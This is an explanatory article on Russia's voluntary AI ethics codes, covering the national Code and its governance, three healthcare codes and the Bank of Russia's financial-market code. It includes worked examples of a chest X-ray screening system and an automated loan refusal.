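# Russia's sector codes of AI ethics in healthcare and finance

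## The national Code and how it produces documents for single sectors

Russia's sector codes of AI ethics are non-binding documents on how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence in a single field. Since late 2024, three have appeared for healthcare (one from the Ministry of Health, one from an industry association, and a joint draft meant to merge the two) and one for finance, from the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank. The more general Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence, or national Code, came first, and organisations have been able to sign it since October 2021. All of these documents are soft regulation, meaning they steer conduct through recommendations and voluntary commitments.

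### Who wrote the national Code

The national Code belongs to the AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance), an association of companies that develop or use AI. The Alliance lists six members: Sber, the country's largest bank; the oil company Gazprom Neft; the internet companies Yandex and VK; the mobile operator MTS; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund.

The state was involved in the Code from the start. President Vladimir Putin called for a moral and ethical code for AI in December 2020, and wanted the profession and business to help write it. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* and CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, both name the AI Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry as authors. The Alliance describes the Code as its own work, done with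 the support of those two state bodies and the Presidential Administration. Whether the state bodies were co-authors or supporters affects how far the Code counts as self-regulation by industry, which is how the Alliance presents it.

Drafts were discussed at the Civic Chamber and the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. According to the Alliance's slide presentation, *AI Ethics Code*, more than 1,000 experts were consulted. Academics also took part, including experts from HSE University in Moscow.

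The first organisations signed the Code on 26 October 2021 at a Moscow forum on AI ethics. They included the Alliance's members, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the Skolkovo technology centre and several universities. According to TASS, the government already planned to make the Code part of the federal AI project and the state's strategy for the information society.

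### What the Code covers

The English version of the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* opens with two limits on its scope. It covers only civilian systems, and it applies, at any stage from design to use, to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already settle. Medicine and banking are heavily regulated, so the second limit leaves the Code less to cover in such fields, and its scope shrinks further when new laws settle more questions.

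The Code calls the people it addresses "AI actors". The term covers developers, customers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, experts who test systems, people who draft standards and regulations, and anyone else whose actions can affect what an AI system does. It also covers foreigners if the system runs in Russia or affects people there.

The principles come under six headings. The first puts human interests and rights above everything else, and the Code makes this human-centred approach the "central criterion" for judging an AI actor's behaviour. Under it, AI actors are to preserve people's freedom to decide for themselves, obey the law, and check that their algorithms and data do not intentionally discriminate. The word "intentionally" narrows that last duty considerably, as does an exception under which treating groups of users differently is not discrimination if the AI actor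 openly declares it. AI actors should also assess risks over the long term, including effects on society and on human rights. For critical applications the Code welcomes an outside assessor "in special cases", provided that the assessment does not harm the system's performance or security and protects the developer's trade secrets.

Under the Code's second heading, responsibility, AI actors should give ethics attention in proportion to the risk. Nobody should use AI to cause harm, and AI actors should take precautions against morally unacceptable consequences that they can reasonably foresee. They should also protect personal data and the system itself from intruders. They should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system when it affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and should let them end the interaction. The Commission that administers the Code has since written,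 in answer to a common question, that such disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement. The state should control the use of "strong", or universal, AI.

Under the third heading, which covers human responsibility, AI actors are not to hand moral choices to a system, and a person or legal entity must always answer for the consequences of the system's work. Where reasonably applicable, a human should be able to cancel a system's socially or legally significant decisions. RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko cited this part of the Code in a lecture in September 2026.

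Under the remaining headings, AI actors should use systems for their stated purpose and where they benefit people. They should put the development of the technology above competition by comparing products honestly, warning one another of critical vulnerabilities and making data more available. They should also give users truthful information about the capabilities, limits and harms of these systems.

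The Russian original of these principles, the AI Alliance's *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, mainly distinguishes between what AI actors *должны* do and what is only recommended (*рекомендуется*). The English version uses "must", "should" and "are encouraged", but most of its "musts" and "shoulds" translate the same verb, *должны*. The Code uses this stronger verb for obeying the law, avoiding intentional discrimination and protecting data, while it only recommends risk assessment and telling users about AI. Even the stronger verb creates no legal duty of its own, because signatories only agree, voluntarily, to follow the Code's recommendations.

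### The clause on sector documents

The Code's principles are not specific to hospitals or banks, and it has no rules about patients, diagnoses or loans. The Alliance's presentation did use a medical example to show why ethics mattered, describing a system that chose patients for additional care mainly by their financial situation.

According to its introduction, the Code's provisions "can be expanded and/or specified for individual groups of AI Actors" in later "industry-specific or local documents on ethics in the field of AI". Whoever writes such a document should consider how the technology is developing, the tasks in question, the class and purpose of the system, the level of risk, and the setting in which people use it.

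The clause does not specify who may write or approve a sector document, whether the Alliance must be consulted, or what happens if a sector document conflicts with the national Code. The words "expanded" and "specified" do suggest that sector documents should add to the Code or make it more detailed, not depart from it. The clause is best read as a permission that a sector code written inside the Alliance can rely on, but that a ministry or regulator does not need in order to write its own.

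Sector documents may also resemble the Code because they share its vocabulary. The Code does not define artificial intelligence. Its terms take their meaning from the legal acts, technical standards and "strategic planning documents" in force. The first planning document it lists is the National AI Strategy, Russia's plan for developing AI up to 2030, which the president approved by decree No. 490 in 2019 and has since amended. When the Strategy's definitions change, so does the meaning of the Code's terms. Two documents that draw on the Strategy can therefore sound alike without either borrowing from the other, and a shared definition is weak evidence that a sector code was based on the national one.

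The Alliance later produced an English edition, also titled *AI Ethics Code*, for signatories abroad. It keeps the principles and the clause on sector documents but replaces the references to Russian law and the Strategy with references to each signatory's national legislation.

### From application to Commission

The second part of the Code sets out how it is implemented. The details are in the regulations of the Commission for the Implementation of the Code (the Commission), which the Alliance posted as *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023).

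An organisation joins by sending the Alliance a signed application, on paper, by email or through a website. It becomes a signatory when the Commission approves it. In doubtful cases the Commission can discuss the candidate further or refer it to a Supervisory Board, which brings together state bodies, business, experts and religious denominations. The Code's one practical incentive to join is that the state or a business partner may take membership into account when deciding on support measures or other dealings.

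The new signatory then joins a public register that the Alliance keeps. It can leave the register at its own request. It can also be removed for breaking the Code, or if the Commission confirms that it does not meet the Code's requirements. Neither the Code nor the regulations set a heavier penalty.

The register has grown quickly, and often in batches. In October 2021 Chernyshenko expected more than 100 signatories by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reported 820 by September 2024, more than half of whom (423) had signed on the occasion of a single technology congress. The AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reported more than 900 in June 2025, over 80 of them foreign. The latest count, from the Code's official site, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*,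 was 1,294 in April 2026. These totals measure how many organisations have applied and won approval, not whether any of them changed what they do afterwards.

Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer, ideally on joining and otherwise within two months. The officer puts the Code into practice inside the organisation, passes on the Commission's decisions and supplies the Commission with information. If an officer repeatedly misses meetings or ignores requests for information without good reason, the Alliance may ask the signatory to choose someone else. A signatory can also set up an internal ethics committee for disputed questions. The Alliance has written model regulations for the officer (*Типовое положение об Уполномоченном по этике искусственного интеллекта*, 2023) and the committee (*Типовое положение о Внутреннем Комитете по этике искусственного интеллекта*, 2023).

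The ethics officers meet at least once a year and elect the Commission and its chair for two-year terms. The Commission has an odd number of members, at least seven, with a balance between companies on one side and scientific and public organisations on the other. It meets quarterly and decides by simple majority if at least half its members take part. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank was its chair in April 2026, and the other members came from Yandex, MTS, universities, law, medical technology and elsewhere. Signatories thus govern the Code through a body they elect, but the Alliance, the association of large companies that created the Code, runs the secretariat and organises the meetings, the votes and the register.

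Under clause 1.4 of the regulations, the Commission does not consider how executive, legislative, judicial or supervisory bodies, or the Bank of Russia, implement the Code, although the Alliance encourages state bodies to sign it. This exclusion matters for sector codes because it covers both of their state authors, the Ministry of Health and the Bank of Russia.

The Code recommends that methods, guidelines and checklists accompany it to help AI actors follow its principles. It also allows AI actors to compile a public set of best and worst practices, chosen by criteria that the professional community sets.

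### Working groups and what they produce

Working groups do most of this writing. The Commission's members can decide to create one, as can the assembly of ethics officers. A group may include people from business, science and government, as well as experts whose organisations have not signed the Code. Its head becomes a member of the Commission. The Commission may delegate some of its decisions to a group. Otherwise, the group's drafts presumably follow the ordinary rule and need a majority vote in the Commission, then the chair's approval.

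The regulations originally named three general groups: one to develop a method for assessing the risks and human impact of AI systems, one to collect best practices, and one to evaluate how well signatories carry out the Code. By April 2026 the site listed seven groups, including new ones for medicine, education, justice and journalism. The Commission's listed functions do not include sector codes, but the regulations let it create groups "to implement certain provisions" of the Code (the site's English wording), and the clause on sector documents is one such provision.

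*From Principles to Practice* (2025), an overview from the Russian technology conference Global Digital Forum, sorts the resulting documents into several kinds, which carry different levels of commitment.

A declaration is a short statement on one subject. The Alliance's circle has issued declarations on generative AI, the responsible export of technology and general-purpose robotics. Companies sign at least some of them separately from the Code.

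Recommendations, also called guidelines, are practical advice from the Commission on one technology or one problem, whatever the industry. Some cover recommender systems and self-driving vehicles. The AI Alliance has published another set on digital imitations of living, dead and invented people. The Commission's recommendations on transparency, *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта и информационных систем на их основе* (2023), are organised by when a developer discloses information: at the start, when new information appears, and when a potential customer is judging whether the system suits its needs. The document describes itself as a generalisation of the members' experience and views.

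*The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) is a book edited by Neznamov, with contributions from more than 90 experts. It discusses 42 questions, on subjects ranging from unavoidable collisions in self-driving cars to whether an AI should apologise for giving offence. The chapter on medicine covers four: whether people may treat themselves with AI, whether a doctor may delegate decisions to it, whether it may break bad news to a patient, and whether its use in treatment needs separate consent. Finance has no chapter and appears chiefly in a question about scoring, the practice of rating customers by algorithm. The book is not a document to sign or comply with. Its preface promises solutions and recommendations, but its editors also deny that it gives definitive answers and invite readers to disagree.

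Of these documents, a sector code applies most broadly within its field, because it sets out principles for everyone who makes or uses AI there, as the national Code does for AI in general. The Alliance's code for healthcare was the first to come out of the Commission's groups. A draft for education, *Проект Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта в образовании* (2025), followed in November 2025, and its title page labels it an *отраслевое приложение*, or "sector annex".

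## The three healthcare codes

Four medical software companies signed the national Code in October 2022, a year after its launch. According to the AI Alliance's *MedTech companies have joined the AI Code of Ethics* (2022), they were K-Sky, Third Opinion Platform, Medical Screening Systems and Newdiamed. In July 2023 the Commission set up a working group on the ethics of AI in medicine. Its chair, Andrey Neznamov, told the AI Alliance (2023) that medicine was among the most delicate and fastest-growing uses of AI.

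Three new members joined the Commission at the same meeting: Andrey Vorobyov, co-founder of the medical information service MeDiCase; Ilya Pomerantsev, who headed machine learning at the software company Globus IT; and Anastasia Ugleva, a philosopher at HSE University.

### Two proposals from 2023

Two groups outside the Commission published their own proposals that year. *Ethical Principles of the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Healthcare* (Vasiliev, Gusev, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2023) sets out 19 principles and draws on the national Code, the Russian code of professional ethics for doctors and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI. All but one of its authors worked at Moscow's municipal centre for diagnostics and telemedicine. In summer 2023 the group sent a first version to developers, standards experts and participants in Moscow's experiment with computer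 vision in radiology, and revised it after receiving 66 comments.

The authors plainly distrust the software industry. They accuse it of lobbying for easier registration of medical AI against patients' interests. They cite an American study that found substantial differences between registration files and marketing materials for 19.3% of AI devices, and conclude that developers deliberately misled doctors and patients in one in five cases. However, a mismatch between two documents does not prove that developers intended to mislead anyone.

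Nearly all the duties in the 19 principles therefore fall on developers, and several are specific enough for an outsider to check. Developers should publish their assessment of risks and benefits, and their validation results, in the open literature. They should not reuse a system's training data in its trials. After launch, they should keep monitoring its accuracy in every region and patient group for which they sell it. The system should show doctors and other users when a result comes from AI and what the risks are. Other principles leave more to judgement. For example, developers should "seek a balance" between accuracy and explainability when improving one reduces the other, with no indication of which matters more. The authors would also like independent checks on compliance, but they do not design any.

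Shutova and Begishev (2023), two lawyers from Kazan Innovative University, divided the duties differently in *Draft of an ethical code*. They wrote eleven principles for developers and manufacturers, twelve for medical professionals and two for those who dispose of the devices. The principles for medical professionals include a ban on complete automation and a requirement of voluntary informed consent. Doctors could not force a patient to accept an AI device except in an emergency, and compliance with the code would count in assessments of the quality of their work. Developers would have to run randomised trials and be prepared to answer even for problems caused by incorrect use. This last duty is severe because a manufacturer has little control over how hospitals use its software. Shutova and Begishev wanted their principles to be a basis for future law.

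Neither proposal had official status. But few people wrote about the subject, and one of them, Gusev, worked for both K-Sky and a research institute of the Ministry of Health.

### The Ministry of Health's code

The Ministry announced its own code in December 2024. The known details come from a statement by its press service, which GxP News' *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* and NovaMedica's *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024) carried in the same words. NovaMedica published its report on 13 December. The Ministry's "freelance specialists" (senior doctors outside its staff who advise it) helped draft the code, along with other experts. An interdepartmental working group on AI in medicine then agreed the text. Neither report gives a version number or mentions a ministerial order, so it is unclear whether anyone beyond the working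 group formally approved the code.

The Ministry said the purpose was to protect patients' interests and build trust among medical professionals. Its statement names three basic principles: limited autonomy of AI systems, patient safety and confidentiality of data. It does not define limited autonomy, but the phrase presumably means that software may advise and a doctor decides, since the Ministry describes the devices as support for medical decisions. The health minister, Mikhail Murashko, took that position in an interview two years later, saying that the doctor ultimately makes every decision and that ethical questions must not take second place (Kashevarova, 2026, *Мурашко об ИИ в медицине*).

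When the Ministry announced its code, Russia had registered 38 medical devices that use AI, most of them developed in the country. They analyse material such as X-rays and endoscopy videos. The number had risen to 57 by July 2026, according to Nevinnaya's *ИИ в здравоохранении* (2026) in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. It had reached 61 by December, according to *Мурашко счел ИИ эффективным для повышения качества медпомощи* (2026) in *Vedomosti*.

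The number of devices is modest, but doctors use them on a large scale. Nevinnaya reports that in 2025 such systems processed more than 17 million images and 50 million electronic medical records, and that 237,000 specialists trained on interactive models. These figures do not measure how often doctors changed a diagnosis because of the results, or whether patients did better.

### The Alliance's code and its signatories

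The Commission's side produced a separate text, the AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare*. In the introduction, on the web page where organisations can sign up, the Alliance argues that AI can improve medical care but may also endanger safety and citizens' rights. It says ethical rules should prevent this and help citizens and doctors see the technology in a positive light. As an association of companies that sell AI, the Alliance has an obvious interest in the last aim. The code covers the development, research, introduction and use of medical AI.

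The individual provisions of the Alliance's earlier code are harder to establish. The page now has the joint draft under the heading where a visitor would expect that code, and has no separate summary of it.

The same page lists 30 organisations that have "already signed the Code", without specifying which code. They most likely signed the Alliance health code, because the joint text is a first edition that its authors still expect to change, and organisations rarely commit publicly to a draft. If so, the 30 have not yet accepted whatever the joint code adds, and the Alliance will have to decide whether their signatures carry over or they must sign again. Thirty is far fewer than the national Code's total, though that Code is open to every industry.

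### The joint draft

By 2026, a hospital or developer could consult two codes on the same subject, one from the Ministry that oversees healthcare and one from the industry. On 26 June 2026, the Ministry and the Alliance presented a draft that merges them at a conference on research ethics. The AI Alliance's *At the conference "Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations"* (2026) lists the draft's contributors, including the Ministry's freelance specialists again, several medical universities and academies, Lomonosov Moscow State University and the FinTech Association, a financial industry body. The announcement does not explain the association's role, which may relate to the draft's provisions on using health data across sectors.

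The draft addresses everyone who develops, studies, introduces, uses or decommissions medical AI. According to the AI Alliance, it pays particular attention to four matters:

- Doctors keep the leading role in clinical decisions.
- Patients learn that AI is being used in their care.
- Someone assesses the ethical impact of AI systems.
- Organisations in different sectors have mechanisms for working together when they use health data.

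It also contains recommendations on AI in medical education, scientific research and the development of new medical technologies. The announcement does not specify who would carry out an ethical impact assessment, at what stage, or what would follow from a bad result, and those details will determine whether the assessment is an effective check.

The Alliance describes the draft as combining its own approach with the Ministry's. The doctor's leading role continues the Ministry's principle of limited autonomy, and the rules on health data reflect its concern with confidentiality. The broad scope, which covers everyone involved over a system's whole life, is closer to the Alliance health code and the national Code on which it is based. The duty to inform patients, the impact assessment and the recommendations on education are not among the principles that the Ministry announced in 2024, but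 they may not be new, since they could have been in the full text of its code or in the Alliance's.

The provisions on data bear on a current dispute over access to medical data. Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Institute for System Programming at the Russian Academy of Sciences, told the St Petersburg economic forum in 2026 that developers need unique data from at least 100,000 patients and for now train their models on open international sources. Nevinnaya also describes a survey by the Big Data Association, an industry group, and the law firm Verba Legal. Almost 80% of respondents considered access to medical data critically low. Slightly more than half (53.4%) favoured a mixed system, in which doctors treating a patient could exchange data without consent, researchers could use anonymised data, and commercial users would need the patient's active consent. The survey reflects the views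 of organisations that want the data, and patients might answer differently. The draft promises both confidentiality and easier sharing, but the Alliance's summary does not show when data could be shared without consent.

The draft was opened to public comment through an online survey, and doctors, developers, patient associations, lawyers and bioethics specialists were invited to take part. A working group was to review the proposals, and the roadmap provided for expert consultations and procedures to settle disagreements. The Ministry and the Alliance planned to present the final version in August 2026. In late September the Alliance still described it as forthcoming, and by early December it had apparently not come out, which leaves the joint code a proposal.

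### A self-test and a guide for ethics committees

A developer cannot tell from principles such as "the doctor keeps the leading role" whether a particular product meets them. Two Russian tools are meant to help with this, and they work very differently.

Researchers at HSE University built an index of the "ethicality" of AI systems in medicine, described in *Индекс «этичности» систем искусственного интеллекта в медицине* (Ugleva, Shilova and Karpova, 2024). They first analysed international documents on AI ethics and bioethics, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Then they interviewed 23 doctors and 22 developers about trust in AI, responsibility for errors and the need for ethical review. The doctors included oncologists, radiologists and hearing specialists who had experience with AI.

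The result is a test of 20 questions. For some, the respondent chooses from a set of statements, with or without a limit on the number of choices. Others require a yes or no. A correct answer to a filter question lets the respondent proceed to the next substantive question. A scoring table assigns points to each answer, and the index is calculated from these points. HSE University's *A New Tool Designed to Assess AI Ethics in Medicine* describes the test as a chatbot that developers and operators can use at any time to assess themselves. The university expects it to interest ethics committees, forensic medical experts and certification bodies as well.

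The test measures awareness of ethical risks among the people who build and use an AI system, which is less than its name suggests. Ugleva and colleagues themselves argue that an AI system has no moral properties, and that only the actions of those people can be ethical or unethical. A developer could know all the right answers and still sell a poor product, and because this is a self-test, nobody has to check the answers against the system.

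The paper also criticises other attempts to reduce ethics to "closed" questions with an arithmetical result, as if everyone interpreted moral norms in the same way. Its own index does the same, but the paper argues that earlier methods lacked serious philosophical and sociological research, whereas the index is based on the interviews and the analysis of documents. This research may well have produced better questions, but the objection to scoring the answers still applies.

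The Commission and a Moscow society of general practitioners have approved the index, and MeDiCase and Globus IT have tried and endorsed it. These endorsements are not fully independent, because Ugleva, who led the project, joined the Commission in July 2023 at the same meeting as Vorobyov of MeDiCase and Pomerantsev of Globus IT. HSE University does not report whether any of the three took part in the Commission's decision.

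The other tool is a set of guidelines for people who review clinical trials. *Этическая экспертиза клинических испытаний систем искусственного интеллекта* was written by Gusev, Kobyakova, Kovshirina and colleagues (2024) for the Ministry's Central Research Institute for the Organisation and Informatisation of Healthcare. Under Russian law, software that medical workers are meant to use in treating patients is a medical device, so its maker has to register it with the state, which requires a clinical trial. According to the guidelines, professionals now generally agree that an ethics committee must approve the plan before the trial begins. Committee members may know little about machine learning, so the guidelines explain what to look for.

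A committee should first consider whether there is a good reason to build the system, and then examine the design of the trial. It should check the developer's competence, for instance through a certificate of compliance with ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. Finally, it should examine the training data and the model. If the documentation contains nothing about how the developer created the system, the authors advise against admitting it to a trial.

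Their reasons are largely empirical. They cite a review of 62 studies of models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, in which every model had methodological flaws or biases. They also describe an independent test of an American sepsis-prediction system on 38,000 hospital cases. The system caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 843 of its 6,971 alerts were correct. In Moscow's radiology experiment, systems often became less accurate once doctors used them in practice.

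These guidelines require much more evidence than the HSE index, because the developer has to hand over documents that someone else can examine. One weakness is that a committee reviews the plan before the trial, while some of the risks that worry Ugleva and colleagues, such as doctors losing basic skills or being unable to cope when the system breaks down, appear only after years of use.

### An example: a system that flags chest X-rays

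Suppose a company has built a system that marks possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, and a city clinic wants to use it.

The company first takes its trial plan to an ethics committee. Following Gusev and colleagues, the committee asks where the training images came from. If they came from open international collections with few Russian patients, the system may perform worse in a Russian clinic. The committee also asks how the developer knew which images showed cancer. A label taken from medical records counts as low quality, and an expert's opinion counts as medium. A label counts as high quality only if a more sensitive method, such as a CT scan for an X-ray, or a later repeat examination confirms it. The people who label the images should be at least as qualified as the doctors who will use the system.

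In the trial, every patient undergoes both the new test and an established reference test in random order, and whoever interprets one result does not know the other. The guidelines also require the developer's data to match how common the disease is in the population where doctors will use the system. But one of their model examples is a Moscow set of CT scans from 100 people, 68 of whom had lung cancer, which is a far higher proportion than any screening programme would find. The labels in that set are excellent, however, because a case counted as "normal" only if neither the first scan nor a second one more than 600 days later showed cancer.

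Suppose a system catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of people without cancer. Among those 100 people, it would flag about 61 of the 68 with cancer and 3 of the 32 without, so about 95% of its flags would be right. If the clinic instead screened 1,000 people, of whom 10 had cancer, the system would flag 9 of the 10 and 99 people without cancer, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

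Once the company has registered the system, the clinic can start using it. When the system flags an image, it should show the radiologist that the mark comes from AI, as the 19 Moscow principles require. The radiologist then examines the image and decides, in line with the Ministry's principle of limited autonomy and the joint draft's rule on the doctor's leading role. In the screening example, the radiologist would have to reject more than nine out of ten flags. Ugleva and colleagues argue that a doctor needs a real opportunity to assess a system's output critically, as well as the formal right to do so. A radiologist with a long queue may not have enough time per image for such an assessment.

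The joint draft would also have the clinic inform the patient, but the Alliance's summary mentions no right to refuse. Shutova and Begishev would require consent. Fedotov (2026), in *Применение информационных технологий в здравоохранении*, a law dissertation at Moscow State University, wants legislation requiring doctors to tell patients that they intend to use AI and let them accept or decline. If patients can decline, the clinic needs a way to read their X-rays without the system, and enough radiologists to do so.

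After the sale, the system may become less accurate without anyone noticing if the clinic buys a new X-ray machine or begins to serve an older population. Under the Moscow principles, the developer should monitor for such changes and correct any harm to particular groups of patients. To do so, it needs results from the clinic, including the cancers that the system missed, and therefore an agreed way for the clinic to share patients' data with a private company.

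## The Bank of Russia's code for the financial market

The Bank of Russia wrote the financial sector's only AI ethics code, and it also supervises the firms meant to follow it, including banks, insurers, brokers, microlenders, pension funds and payment operators. It could have written binding rules on AI for many of them but chose to issue recommendations.

### From consultation to information letter

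The Bank of Russia set out its position in a consultation paper in November 2023. According to its own summary, *Artificial intelligence in financial market* (2023), the Bank saw no urgent need to draft special rules for AI. It wanted regulation to depend on the level of risk and to be neutral between technologies.

The paper drew 33 responses: 15 from banks and other credit institutions, six from insurers, and 12 from industry associations, universities, infrastructure firms and AI developers. The Bank of Russia's *Отчет об итогах публичного обсуждения* (2024), its report on them, found that 96% of respondents considered ethical principles, guides and non-binding standards a necessary part of regulating some AI risks, and 89% supported a code specifically for finance. Most respondents were firms that such a code would address, or their suppliers, and the Bank's breakdown lists no consumer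 organisations.

A few respondents objected that the existing codes of AI ethics were sufficient for any industry or needed only additional provisions on finance. At that stage the Bank left both options open.

The responses also showed that only some firms told clients about AI when they used chatbots or made automated decisions on loans and insurance. Respondents suggested considering legislation on a duty to explain to clients the grounds for decisions made with AI, but the final code's provision on explanations is much weaker.

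The Bank sent the code to financial firms on 9 July 2025, attached to an information letter, a form it uses for non-binding recommendations. The letter and code (*Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке*, 2025) cover nearly every kind of financial firm, including foreign banks that operate in Russia through branches. Firms should also make sure that their contractors follow the code, if the Bank does not supervise them. The text takes its definitions from the National AI Strategy and does not mention the national Code.

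### Why the Bank chose soft regulation

Stanislav Korop, then acting director of the Bank of Russia's Financial Technology Department, explained the Bank's approach in its *Five principles for using AI* (2025). He said the Bank had studied regulation worldwide, discussed current practice with firms, and concluded that soft regulation suited the Russian market best "at the current stage".

A second consultation paper, the Bank of Russia's *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), explains the reasoning at greater length. The Bank argues that AI will spread further in finance only if people trust it, and that few do at present. It cites a poll in which 43% of clients viewed AI in banking favourably but only 12% were prepared to let it arrange a loan. The Bank put its principles for trustworthy AI into recommendations rather than binding rules because it wants to encourage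 firms to develop the technology.

Its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, was blunter at a banking congress in May 2026. She called overregulation the main risk in AI and warned that detailed restrictions now would bring everything to a standstill, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). The heads of two large banks, VTB and Alfa-Bank, agreed.

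This is a reasonable argument against writing detailed rules too early. It is less convincing as an argument that the code will win clients' trust, since clients have little reason to rely on a commitment their bank can drop. The Bank of Russia has not yet published evidence that the code has increased clients' trust.

### The five principles

The code aims to raise clients' trust, promote AI in finance and reduce its risks. It sets out five principles, each with measures that the Bank recommends.

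Most measures that clients would notice come under human-centricity. A firm should let clients deal with an employee instead of an AI system. An employee should review a decision made with AI if the client asks. The firm should also measure client satisfaction with AI-based services, check their quality, and consider how age, education or disability might affect the service a person receives.

Under clause 2.5, which is part of the same principle, a firm should explain what a client needs to do for the AI to make the decision that determines whether the client can have the service. This is narrower than a duty to give reasons for a refusal. The firm may withhold the explanation if it has reasonable grounds to believe that giving it could make the AI less effective.

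Under the fairness principle, firms should not take into account nationality, language, race, religion, or membership of political parties and public associations. The list is open-ended, but sex and age are not on it. Firms should check that their data on different social groups is complete, current and reliable. They should use clients' personal data to develop AI only when this would make the system substantially more effective, a test a lender could easily meet with financial data.

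Transparency has three parts. Firms should tell clients that they are using AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances, and give them full and reliable information about its risks and conditions of use. They should also label text, images, audio and video created with large generative models. Clause 4.4 waives the label in three cases:

- The model only edited the material, without substantially changing its content.
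- The use of the model is obvious from the circumstances.
- There is no risk of harm to clients.

Any one of these is enough, and the firm itself judges whether it applies. The Bank later recommended labelling to an international body, the Financial Stability Board, in its response to a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It proposed a label where editing materially alters the content, where the use of AI is not apparent, *or* where clients could suffer harm. Read literally, this is stricter than the code, because a harmless picture that is not recognisable as AI-generated would need a label under the proposal but not under the code.

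The fourth principle covers security, reliability and efficiency, and is mostly about engineering. Firms should record where their data came from and how people labelled it, and correct errors. They should set quality indicators for each system and test it against them during development and regularly once it is in use. They should protect confidential data, including against leaks by employees and clients through generative models. If an AI system stops working, employees should be able to take over its important functions.

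### How a firm should manage AI risks

The fifth principle, responsible risk management, is the most detailed, and the Bank regards it as the way to carry out the other four. A firm should first adopt rules on AI risk, either as a separate document or within its general risk rules, and appoint a person or department to see that everyone follows them. The complexity of the rules can depend on the size and type of the business.

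The firm then compiles a central register of its AI models, with the uses and the risk level of each. To find the risks, it documents how it developed a system, which datasets it used, the conditions of use and who is responsible. It analyses this information and assigns a risk level. Clause 6.7 lists eight factors to consider:

- the area of use, such as client services, risk management or critical processes;
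- whether developers used restricted data;
- the losses or reputational damage that the firm could suffer;
- the number of clients whom the system serves;
- how far people can explain the system's decisions;
- whether a third party developed it;
- whether its data came from third parties or the open internet;
- whether the system has already been involved in risk events, meaning risks that actually materialised.

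The code sets no weights or thresholds for these factors, so two banks could rate the same model differently. The factor on losses covers only the firm's own losses. The code accounts for harm to clients indirectly, through the area of use, the number of clients and the firm's reputation.

The code recommends that employees exercise control over AI decisions specifically when the system is rated high-risk, so a firm can avoid that recommendation by rating a system lower. At every level, the firm should choose measures to reduce the risks it has found, name the people responsible for them, and keep checking for new risks.

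When something goes wrong, the firm should limit the consequences and enter the event in a database. The entry describes what happened, the circumstances that led to it, the measures taken in response and whether the firm has completed them. Employees and clients should have a way to report such events.

### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a client applies for a consumer loan in a bank's app. A scoring model estimates that her risk of default is above the bank's limit, and the app refuses the loan within a minute. The cause is an error in her credit history, which lists a loan she repaid on time as overdue.

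Under the code, the bank should have told her that AI was involved, unless that was obvious. An answer in under a minute suggests that no person made the decision, but many clients would not know whether a fixed formula or an AI model had refused them. She can ask to speak to an employee and to have an employee review the decision. The review matters here because the employee can look at her documents and notice the error, whereas the model would refuse her again on the same data.

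Large banks may not work this way. In interviews for the Bank of Russia's 2025 paper, representatives of systemically important banks (those whose failure would threaten the whole system) described scoring for individuals and small businesses as almost 100% autonomous, with both the loan and the review of the decision fully automated. People mainly develop and validate the models and approve their launch, although they still decide on large applications and complex products. Customers may be able to get a human review through customer service. If they cannot, the banks' handling of the ordinary loans that most people apply for conflicts directly with the code.

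The client can also ask what she should do to get a different answer, which is where the exception in clause 2.5 matters. Suppose the model gives weight to regular payments into an account. If the bank revealed this, some applicants might move money back and forth between accounts to imitate a salary, and the model would become less accurate. The bank therefore has a plausible reason to withhold that detail. It has no such reason to withhold the overdue loan, because correcting a false record improves the model's prediction. But the code does not require the bank to distinguish between these cases, record its reasons for withholding information, or tell the client that it is withholding anything.

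The Bank's own example of good practice goes further than the clause. It is a service that finds the two factors that most lower a client's credit rating and recommends ways to improve them, such as asking a credit bureau to correct a mistake. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank also cited explaining the logic of credit scoring to customers as an example of how AI can make finance more inclusive. Both examples suggest that a bank can often give a useful explanation without revealing the whole model.

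The labelling rule would rarely help this client. A score from a conventional model is not generated content, so the bank would not have to label it. If the bank used a large generative model to write the refusal message, it could still omit the label under one of the three exceptions. The "no risk of harm" exception would probably be hard to justify, since a message that misstated the reason for refusal could send her to a more expensive lender.

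The bank should have an entry for the model in its register, a description of the training data, the name of whoever is responsible for the model's use, and the results of its quality checks. The model would probably count as high-risk because it serves many clients and uses confidential data. However, a bank that measures risk by its own losses will focus more on mistaken approvals, which can cost it the whole loan, than on mistaken refusals, which cost it only the interest it would have earned. If the employee finds that the same error affected other applicants, the bank should record a risk event and track the correction.

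### What firms were doing when the code appeared

In July 2025, the month it published the code, the Bank surveyed 252 organisations, including 103 credit institutions and 20 insurers. It chose mainly the leading firms in each part of the market, so the banks in the sample held 90% of the banking sector's assets and the insurers held 80% of the insurance sector's. The results therefore represent large firms better than the typical small firm.

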